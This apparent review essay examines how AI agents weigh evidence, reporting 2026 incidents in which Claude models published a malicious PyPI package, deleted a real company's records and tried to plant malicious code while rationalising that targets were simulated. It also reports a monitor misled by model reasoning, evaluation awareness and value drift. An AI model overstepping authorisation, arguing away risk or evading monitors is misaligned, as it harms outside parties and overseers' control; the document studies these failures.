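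*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can recognize that their search tool has stopped returning anything relevant and still keep using it. The researchers questioned the agents in copies of the session, which were then discarded, and the agents called 97–100% of the results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284, although it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer at that point.

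In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) found instead that agents can fail to believe what they observe. They examined 100 cases from simulated household tasks in which an agent's reasoning had ignored what it had just observed. By questioning the agents at each stage, they found that the agents formed a strong but wrong expectation after acting, and the actual result barely weakened it. Adding a correct description of the situation fixed the belief and raised the success rate, but the description also repeated the evidence, so it may have worked partly by drawing attention to that evidence.

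Showing an agent the evidence directly can test whether it errs because it missed that evidence. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed a decisive record from 43 tasks, so that agents no longer had grounds to act. Qwen3.8-Flash still acted in 23 of them. When the researchers showed it the relevant tool responses, with the record still missing, it acted in 13. Some of its mistakes therefore came from not looking for the record, or from not noticing that it was missing.

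Asking about a finding can also make an agent notice it for the first time, so neglect would look like a failure to use a belief. The developer should therefore first ask the copy an open question, such as "What have you found that matters for this task?" If the copy mentions the note but doubts it, the agent has rejected the note; if the copy leaves it out, the agent has probably overlooked it. Both neglect and failure to use a belief happen in practice. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules, including the right one, and then guessed without consulting it. Another agent noticed that its proposed molecule didn't fit the measurements and submitted it anyway.

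In recorded failures, agents more often leave evidence of their error unmentioned than acknowledge it and carry on. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, and 68 of them contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents never mentioned that evidence in 41 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in 7. Since the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

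The test also needs false notes. If every note were true, an agent that follows all of them would get a perfect score, even though it would also connect to any server an attacker named in a note. The developer should vary who wrote the note and whether the agent can check the address. A good agent will follow true notes more often than false ones, and will check before acting when it can't tell whether a note is true.

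## Checking whether contrary evidence changes what an agent does

The note about the new server tests whether an agent uses a finding when little depends on it. In 2026, several Claude models faced a harder version of this test by accident. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the real internet and attacked real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents and reports experiments on three of them.

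All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skills by having a model find hidden data on a made-up company's network. A partner firm had built the exercises, and a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it then decided that it was probably still in a simulation. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026),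 it decided this because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identities, although they were genuine, and because the systems' clocks showed 2026. Gemini 3 had made much the same mistake about the date. When the outside systems installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

### The same evidence, alone and in context

The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident by itself and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated an output that way in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the outputs as part of a simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

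This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the incident was busy with a task. The copies also hadn't read the prompt, which gave the original model good reason to start out believing it was in a simulation. But a strong prior doesn't explain why the model held on to that belief for so long, because the prompt described an ordinary exercise network with no way out, which is very different from a copy of the whole internet, including companies that react to what the model does.

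Suppose a reader of the prompt gives the ordinary network a probability of 98.9%, a connection left open by mistake 1%, and a copy of the internet 0.1%. Suppose also that an ordinary network would produce what Mythos 5 saw only once in 10,000 times. (These numbers are invented.)

ordinary network: 0.989 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001
connection left open by mistake: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
copy of the internet: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001
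posterior for the open connection = 0.01 / 0.0111 ≈ 0.90

No output can rule out a perfect copy, just as none could rule out the simulated 2026 that Gemini 3 suspected. But a perfect copy is unlikely from the start, because hardly anyone would build one for an exercise, while configuration mistakes are common. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it found various other such mistakes when it checked its recent internal tests.

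The researchers also paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though the model had kept seeing signs that the systems were real. The rate rose again to about 40% after the software replaced the conversation with a summary for the second time. It had fallen after the first summary, so summaries don't reliably correct the problem.

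Other influences on the answers were smaller. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time just after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions, a difference too small to mean much. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. The evidence about the environment was the same in both cases, so the model's answers can't have depended on that evidence alone.

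Tools that interpret a model's internal activity gave weaker hints of the same kind. One of them, which translates the activity into sentences, picked up a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called it simulated. Such tools can invent content, and Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive.

### Acknowledging reality and carrying on

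The researchers tested whether a different belief would have changed Mythos 5's actions by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded session, often with one item edited. They reran Mythos 5 from a point where it was still exploring and from another where it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point, they added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details, or signs that the systems were fake.

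At the second point, signs of reality raised how often the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% of reruns to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, whichever signs it saw. At the first point, it took such actions in 74% to 89% of reruns across all conditions. In one rerun, the model noted that the package index looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

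The 88% figure counts every rerun in which the model raised the possibility that the target was real, even as a hedge, so it doesn't measure how likely the model thought that was. When the researchers asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 17% of reruns with signs of reality, 10% with no added signs and 3% with signs of fakery. These figures combine both points, and the margins of error for the first two overlap. The added signs may therefore have changed what the model mentioned more than what it believed, which would partly explain why its actions barely changed.

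The researchers succeeded with a blunter intervention, adding one line to a tool output to state that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never tried to publish the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it. The model could therefore act on the difference between real and simulated systems, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

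### The momentum effect

Anthropic suspected that the model kept going partly because it had already been doing so. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope and varied how many of the model's turns came between the message and the harmful action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
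|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| no reminder | 0% |

The scope of the task did not change during those three turns. Only the model's own activity was added, and that is not evidence about what the user allowed. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Momentum may also have affected how the models interpreted new evidence, since a model already committed to a plan can continue with it only by interpreting the evidence to fit.

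The experiment doesn't fully separate momentum from forgetting. A reminder three turns back is both further away in the text and followed by behaviour that contradicts it. Filling the gap with unrelated turns would show whether distance alone weakens the reminder. Whichever is the cause, a test that puts the reminder immediately before the action will make an agent look more responsive than it is during long tasks.

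### A wrong conclusion and a wrong assumption

Unlike Mythos 5, an internal research model of similar ability tried to find out where it was. Its assigned target had shut down after 24 hours, and while searching for it, the model reached the public internet. The model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it had reached was real, then concluded that it was in a sealed replica.

The evidence was somewhat mixed. Some websites had genuine certificates, but a well-known public storage folder was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model judged 31% of what it found to be signs of a real system, 38% to be signs of a simulation and 24% to be ambiguous. A separate copy that saw the same items one at a time judged 66% to be signs of a real system. In 75% of reruns, the model again mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation. When the researchers later suggested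 that it had treated the evidence unevenly, it always conceded at least part of the point but changed its conclusion in only 28% of answers.

The internal model eventually recognised that its target was a real company and stopped its attack, but when the researchers reran the session from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each block of ten actions offered the same independent chance, the model would be more likely than not to stop within about 130 actions, but it might never stop if the outcome of one block largely determined the next. Replacing the company's name with an invented one lowered the ten-action stopping rate to zero, and starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real raised it to 100%.

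Part of the problem was that the model had no way to give up. When new instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every rerun, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but the command didn't work.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the agent mentioned earlier that took a similarly named real company for part of its exercise. When questioned during the attack, it correctly answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time it wrongly answered that it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers asked who had given that authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

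Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's site in about 67% of reruns when an official record showed that the business was years old, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the system prohibiting access cut this to 23%, with nearly all of the remaining interaction limited to reading, and a firmer note from the user cut it to zero. An experimenter who varied only the evidence that the company was real would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.7 ignores evidence, since it did respond to evidence about authorisation.

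### A failure of belief and a failure of decision

Anthropic attributes the incidents to two problems. It calls the first biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm.

In one exchange, researchers asked a copy of Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. They pointed out that it had promised not to take this step against a real target and asked why it was going ahead. It replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1–2% or less. The model had received no new evidence between the two answers, but a lower estimate would help justify continuing. Across the cases where the model had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when the researchers asked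 why it was continuing, and it stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

Even the lower figure could have justified stopping. If the loss is 100 times the gain, as in the earlier folder example, an agent should stop once the risk passes about 1%. Publishing malicious software for anyone to install could easily do more than 100 times as much harm as finishing an exercise does good. The model had a partial defence, since this step only registered an account and it said it would abort if later checks looked genuine. But in the original session it went on to publish the package.

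Opus 4.7 is a second example. When the researchers asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. That is far too high a risk to justify deleting somebody's records, but Opus 4.7 deleted them.

These models went ahead even after stating a small chance of real harm, which suggests a problem in how they made decisions. Mythos 5 also read the evidence quite differently from its copies, which suggests a problem in how it formed beliefs. Correcting only one of these problems could leave an agent dangerous, because it could still act despite its doubts or argue them away.

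### From a configuration mistake to biased reasoning

In its first, more lenient account, on July 30, 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as intended. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, which led them, "arguably reasonably", to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic also noted that its newest model had stopped when it recognised that a target was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

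A month later, Anthropic named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm as likely causes, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded the signs. By September 9, it had the results of the experiments, and it then wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It had relied on the models' written reasoning because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The newest model's decision to stop also turned out to be rare.

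A monitoring program made a similar mistake. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 session through a monitor that uses another Claude model to check transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness. When the monitor could see Mythos 5's reasoning, it concluded from it that the environment was simulated and flagged only about 1% of actions. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

Some of the July account still holds. The false statement in the prompt made it more plausible that the environment was a simulation, and Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to hide what it was doing. In August it advised testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply when a description of the environment turns out to be false.

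The experiments have limits. The wording of a question changed the answers, and language models graded most of the results. Reruns that start in the middle of a session contain the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. The detailed results for Mythos 5 come from one session, so they show more about why that session went wrong than about how often others would.

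### A second investigation of Mythos 5

A separate incident occurred in July during a hacking exercise for which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person.

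Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran that session in a simulator. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model received to include as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After all 16, it still attacked in every rerun. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 reruns. A test that only asked questions would have missed the problem, because the model's answers changed as they should have.

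The researchers also listed 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Every invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless mistakes should sometimes favor the opposite conclusion. People who know the right answer may notice bad arguments for the wrong one more easily, but Mythos 5 also used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones.

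### Later models and added training

Anthropic reran the three sessions with newer models, starting just before a harmful step. The table shows the approximate share of reruns in which the model didn't take that step.

| Session | Model from the incident | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

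In new simulated exercises whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their rates may therefore overstate how often they would do so on the real internet, though Mythos 5 had also stated that its environment was simulated when it wasn't.

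Suspicion of being tested could also make newer models look better than they are. In 100 simulated scenarios from Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. They may have behaved better because they recognised the test. The problem may be growing. The forum user cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, in Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

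Anthropic has better evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It developed exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these exercises out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and staff found the version without them more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a follow-up, researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of these exercises. Its bias score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Each score is an average over 60 simulated runs graded by another model.

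The cause of the bias is uncertain. Mild forms of it appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training sessions early on and in about 2% later, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded them consistently. But many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests this may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That assumption would be accurate in training but badly wrong for an agent with access to real systems.

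Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents, and AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR assessment published in October, covers a related document but draws only on Anthropic's August risk report.

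## Keeping values and stances steady over a long session

An agent's opinions can shift during a session even when nobody is trying to mislead it. After reading several books for a report, or discussing a moral question with a user for an hour, it may answer a question differently than it would have at the start. Some of these changes are welcome. An agent that reads good evidence about minimum wages should revise its predictions about their effects, and may reasonably change its opinion on whether to have one. But its honesty, or its refusal to help build a weapon, shouldn't depend on what it has been reading.

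### The same question before and after

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context window with text, and asked the question again. In some tasks, two models that disagreed discussed the question, which was either a moral dilemma or a request that one would accept and the other would refuse. In others, a model read a long political text or researched it online, then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and abortion. Seven of the texts were conservative and seven were progressive, and the researchers cut each off at 80,000 words.

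They also measured behaviour. In one task, the model ran a border checkpoint through software tools and had to approve or deny an applicant. Another model then judged which political stance the decision implied. The table shows the share of stated answers that changed, then the share of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% / 41% | 73% / 43% | 14% / 10% | 2% / 10% |
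| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% / 40% | 27% / 38% | 18% / 18% | 11% / 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24% / 18% | 24% / 19% | 7% / 16% | 5% / 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% / 24% | 38% / 25% | 12% / 9% | 10% / 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13% / 26% | 10% / 24% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27% / 23% | 11% / 25% |

(Grok 4's 23% for actions after reading is doubtful, because the study's book-by-book results average about 32%.)

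Grok 4 shifted the most after reading texts in its context, changing an average of 27% of its answers across all fourteen. It changed 34% after the conservative texts, 51% after two of them, and 20% after the progressive texts. AIhub's summary of the study, *The malleable mind* (2026), mistakenly attributes the shift on more than a quarter of the questions to training on conservative philosophy. Grok 4 was not trained on the texts, and the average includes the progressive ones.

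The gap was wider when Grok 4 rated its agreement from 0 to 100. Conservative texts moved its ratings away from its original side by an average of 37 points, while progressive texts moved them by about zero. So many of the answers that changed after it read progressive texts may have been noise, or shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out. Geng and colleagues suggest that conservative texts had more effect because the models already leaned progressive, which left them more room to move the other way.

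Two details of the study make GPT-5's 55% shift after a debate less alarming. The researchers picked questions on which the two models disagreed, and a capable reasoner's disagreement is a reason to doubt one's own answer. Claude also tended to refuse the risky requests and persuade GPT-5 that they might be harmful, so some of GPT-5's shifts were probably towards caution.

The measure of behaviour is weaker than the measure of stated beliefs. In the border checkpoint scenario, one model denied entry to an applicant whose documents were missing, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. The model may just have been applying the rules. Still, stated beliefs changed mostly in the first rounds of a conversation, while actions kept changing as it went on. A developer who only asks the agent for its opinion could miss later changes in its behaviour.

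*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found less drift when models played simulated people with assigned values through repeated conversations. By the stricter of two measures, values drifted in 1.9% of the people GPT-4o played and 6.4% of those Gemma-4-E4B played. But the study compared the first two conversations with the whole history, including those two, so it would understate any late change.

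### How far arguments move a model

When a model reads a whole book, it is hard to tell which part had the effect. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used short arguments instead in *MILLSTONE*. They asked models 107 contested questions from a Britannica website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport, and worded each neutrally. The prompt included no arguments, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered all the questions, and four more answered the ten on which the first five disagreed most.

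Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removing them every time after reading arguments in favour, and opposed removal 97% of the time after reading arguments against. Sometimes one argument outweighed three. For example, Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, negatively after reading only arguments against it, but did so only 7% of the time when the prompt also included one argument in favour. That argument probably shouldn't have counted for so much unless it was far stronger than the others.

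Claude Opus 4 often declined to take sides, including 83% of the time on gun control. It stopped refusing when the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic had trained the model to stay out of such disputes. If so, this failure is easier to criticise than a change of opinion, because balanced arguments give the model no reason to start taking sides.

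The study also scores each model's open-mindedness, and Grok 3 scored well above the others on the ten hardest questions. A high score isn't necessarily good, because the formula counts only complete changes of side and gives the most weight to changes after balanced arguments, when a model has the least reason to change. Triedman and Shmatikov don't say how open-minded a model should be, since users' answers will depend on whether they share the model's original view.

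### When a shift is an error

A program can compute the correct posterior for a coin, but nobody can compute one for reparations or abortion, where people disagree about values as well as facts. An agent should take into account a good argument it had overlooked, so a change in its stance doesn't by itself prove a mistake. However, a political book presents one side's best case, and somebody would have written it whether or not that side was right. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) makes a similar distinction for human users, between revising a view because of new evidence and drifting because a chatbot keeps nudging them.

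The martingale test from earlier can detect an error here without a correct answer to compare against. Before a model opens *The Conservative Mind*, it can predict that the book will argue for conservatism. Reading it should therefore make the model more conservative only if the case is stronger than it expected, and less conservative if the case is weaker. Over many such books, these shifts should roughly cancel out. Geng and colleagues instead found that reading consistently moved stated beliefs towards the politics of the text, which suggests over-updating.

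One possible defence is that the models had underrated the conservative case, so the books kept making stronger arguments than the models had predicted. GPT-5 gave the conservative answer to only about 22% of the survey questions at the start. But many of the books are by famous writers, including Burke, Marx and Rawls, whose arguments were almost certainly in the models' training data.

A second experiment raises more doubt about whether the models were weighing arguments. On a smaller set of ten questions and three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers. It still changed 90% after the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. If passages about gun control had persuaded the model about gun control, removing them should have weakened the effect. The method for choosing sentences was crude, though, and a general principle can be relevant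 to a policy without mentioning it. Even so, the result looks less like persuasion than like a model taking on a personality from a long run of examples.

### Testing for drift

*AMEL* (2026) offers a useful way to measure how a model's past judgements bias its new ones. The model judges the same items with no history, after a history of 90% "yes" judgements, after one of 90% "no" judgements, and after an even mix. The bias did not grow as the histories lengthened from 5 to 50 turns, so a short history may be enough to reveal it.

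For opinions, a developer could also vary the order of the material. Suppose a model answers a question about rent control 100 times under each of these conditions (the results are invented):

| What the model reads first | Answers in favour |
|---|---|
| nothing (a fresh session) | 70 |
| unrelated text of the same length | 68 |
| the case for | 90 |
| the case against | 35 |
| the case for, then the case against | 45 |
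| the case against, then the case for | 85 |

Length alone makes no clear difference. The last two rows contain the same material in a different order, so the arguments can't explain the 40-point gap between them. Their average is 65, close to the fresh session, so balanced reading hardly changes this model's view on average. But the last text it reads has far too much influence.

A model that answered 70 in every row would look steady, but it might be ignoring everything it reads. The test therefore needs another condition with sound new evidence that should change the answer, such as a new study of rent control's effects in one city. It could also vary who makes the argument. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when the researchers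 varied the position argued independently of the user's politics.

The comparison with a fresh session also requires an estimate of how often answers change by chance. In *AMEL*, repeated answers without any history matched the majority answer 95.9% of the time, so two runs would differ on up to 8% of items even without drift. If the models in Geng and colleagues' study were about as noisy, the smallest shifts in the table could be due to chance. Their significance tests compared the share of changed answers with zero, but the share that changes on simple repetition would be a better baseline.

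*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is about changes to models after release, but two of its precautions seem just as relevant within a session. Developers should test with reasoning both on and off, because a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. They should also report results for each trait separately, since an overall average can hide a large change in one of them.

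### Commitments that arguments aren't supposed to move

Developers want their models to hold some views more firmly than others. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies mostly on judgement but includes a short list of hard constraints, things Claude should never do whatever the instructions or arguments. One forbids Claude to help create weapons that could cause mass casualties. Another, which Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) singled out, forbids it to "kill or disempower" humanity.

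Claude isn't supposed to weigh these constraints against other considerations. If it meets a compelling argument for crossing one, including one it came up with itself, it can grant that the argument is interesting and still decline. Anthropic thinks the stakes are high enough, or genuine exceptions rare enough, that a fixed response is worth its downsides. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat any conclusion in serious conflict with basic values that most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step seems.

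OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. No developer or user can override the root rules at the top, which are mostly prohibitions. Context alone can change the guidelines at the bottom. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. Tool results, quoted documents and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default.

Under the same document, a model shouldn't let lower-ranking content affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles, even if that content is a moral appeal or something the model wrote earlier. The rule about the model's own messages matters in long sessions because of the momentum effect seen in Mythos 5. These provisions come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later updates, mainly about teenagers and false premises, and neither announcement mentions a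 change to the ranking.

OpenAI wants its fixed rules to be few as well as firm. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would become a judge of morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI therefore lets users and developers change most defaults.

### Why a persuasive argument can be a warning

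Suppose an agent meets a persuasive argument for crossing one of its firm lines. The argument may be right, but someone may also be manipulating the agent, or its own reasoning may have gone astray. With invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives:

| What is going on | How common | Chance that such an argument appears | Probability once it has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| a genuine exception | 1 in 1,000,000 sessions | 90% | 0.8% |
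| manipulation or faulty reasoning | 1 in 1,000 sessions | 10% | 90% |
| neither, such as a philosophy class | all other sessions | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |

The agent takes the argument into account and now considers a genuine exception about 8,000 times as probable as before. But manipulation or faulty reasoning is still over 100 times as probable as a genuine exception. Even if crossing the line rightly did ten times as much good as crossing it wrongly did harm, the probability of a genuine exception would have to be about 9% to justify crossing.

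The calculation depends on exceptions being rare. If they were as common as manipulation and faulty reasoning, at 1 in 1,000 sessions, the same argument would make an exception 89% likely. The reasoning therefore suits mass-casualty weapons but not rent control, where either side might well be right.

So far, this supports strong suspicion but not an absolute rule, since enough evidence could still raise the probability from 0.8% to above 9%. The case for a fixed rule is that the agent would have to estimate these probabilities with the same reasoning that may have gone wrong. Mythos 5's reasoning went wrong when it lowered its estimate of harm without new evidence. A manipulator can also keep trying. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, and whoever finds a version that works can reuse it on other copies of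 the model.

### If the commitment itself is wrong

Fixed commitments also preserve mistakes. If a developer gets a commitment wrong, every copy of the model will make the same error, and no argument in a session can correct it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic's admission that parts of its current thinking may later look "deeply wrong in retrospect", along with its intention to revise the constitution.

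The usual reply is that a correction can happen outside the session. An agent can find an argument convincing, decline to act on it, and tell its user or developer why. The developer can then see whether the same objection comes up in unrelated sessions, consult people with no stake in the task, and take months to decide. An agent in the middle of a conversation with one person can do none of this. OpenAI revised its rules in this way in October 2025, when it clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool results as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user wants.

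Declining by mistake is also usually safer than acting by mistake. The firmest rules are mostly prohibitions, so an agent can nearly always obey them by doing nothing, and OpenAI's document makes inaction the default when two root rules conflict. This argument is weaker in an emergency, where doing nothing could cause irreversible harm before anyone revises the rule.

It also assumes that the developer will listen. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic commit to consulting the latest Claude Opus and the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell on every change to the constitution, and to announcing publicly whenever it overrides either of them.

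## Correcting how an agent weighs evidence

A developer who finds that an agent updates too much or too little can calculate its beliefs outside the model, keep a record of them, retrain the model or change what the session contains. Each method can cause the opposite error. A developer can easily make a gullible agent doubt more, for example, but it may then doubt evidence it needs to accept.

### Combining the prior and the evidence by formula

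Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe a system that searches scientific datasets for surprising patterns. It proposes a hypothesis, runs code to test it, and measures how far the result moves a language model's belief. To find the prior, the software asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results. It then adds the results to the prompt and asks another 30 times. If the model answers "true" *j* times in the first round and *k* times in the second, the formulas are

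prior = Beta(1 + j, 31 − j)
posterior = Beta(1 + j + k, 61 − j − k)

The answers serve as pseudo-counts. The first round has a weight of 32, including 2 for an even starting point, and the second a weight of 30.

In February 2026, the researchers added a test of whether the formula was necessary. GPT-4o gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a prior probability of 96%. They then presented 25 facts that supported it and 25 that contradicted it. With the facts simply placed in the prompt, the model's belief fell to 51%, as if it had no prior at all. The formula gives a weighted average (assuming 30 answers per round):

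(32 × 0.96 + 30 × 0.51) / 62 ≈ 0.74

Whether 74% is a better answer depends on how the facts were chosen. If someone picked 25 equally strong facts for each side, the facts cancel out and the belief should stay at 96%. But suppose the facts are a random sample, and 80% of such facts would be favourable if the hypothesis were true and 50% if it were false. An even split would then be much more likely if the hypothesis were false, so the belief should fall below 0.1%. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, because it weights the evidence by how often the software asked the question and not by a likelihood ratio.

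The formula can give strong evidence too little weight. The pandas agent started at 20%, and the error message should have raised that to 93%. Even if the model answered "the function is gone" all 30 times after seeing the error, the formula would give only 59%. The February version lets the user give the evidence more weight. A weight of 11 would raise the pandas answer to 93%, but it would also lower the health answer to 55%, so no single weight suits both. A developer could instead ask the model for the likelihood ratio and have a program multiply it by the prior odds. The main source of error would then be the model's judgement of the evidence.

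The answer choices the software offers also matter. A model that is 75% sure may answer "true" almost every time, which makes it look certain. The February version therefore offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the option not to comment.

A prior can also go out of date during a session. AutoDiscovery originally asked the model for each prior without showing it earlier findings, so a result that followed from those findings still counted as a surprise. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, added the 25 most similar earlier findings to the prompt before asking for the prior. In runs of 200 hypotheses, this cut the average number of surprises from about 85 to 53. Including every earlier finding worked slightly less well and, in longer runs, used more than eight times as many tokens. The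 selected findings removed 54% of the original surprises, but they sometimes misled the model and created new surprises equal to 16% of the original number. The measure also compares the model's prior only with its own later belief, which may be wrong.

### Keeping a record of beliefs

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stores an agent's beliefs about its environment outside the model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each belief has the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen". With each belief, the system also records the objects it covers, a way to test it, and the evidence so far.

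A surprising outcome prompts the software to form a hypothesis, but that outcome doesn't count as evidence for it. In most of the tests, the hypothesis became a rule only after it had held for at least two objects in at least two episodes. The agent could wait for such cases to arise, and it could run an experiment only if the result might change its next decision. The software fixes in advance what would count for or against the hypothesis. A later counterexample narrows the rule, and the software stops using a rule that no longer has enough support.

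In one household task, an agent had to cool a mug. The control agent, which had no learned rules, tried to cool it from across the kitchen and never recovered. EvoBelief had a rule that cooling works only at the open fridge, which it had formed with bread and confirmed with lettuce. It walked to the fridge and finished the task.

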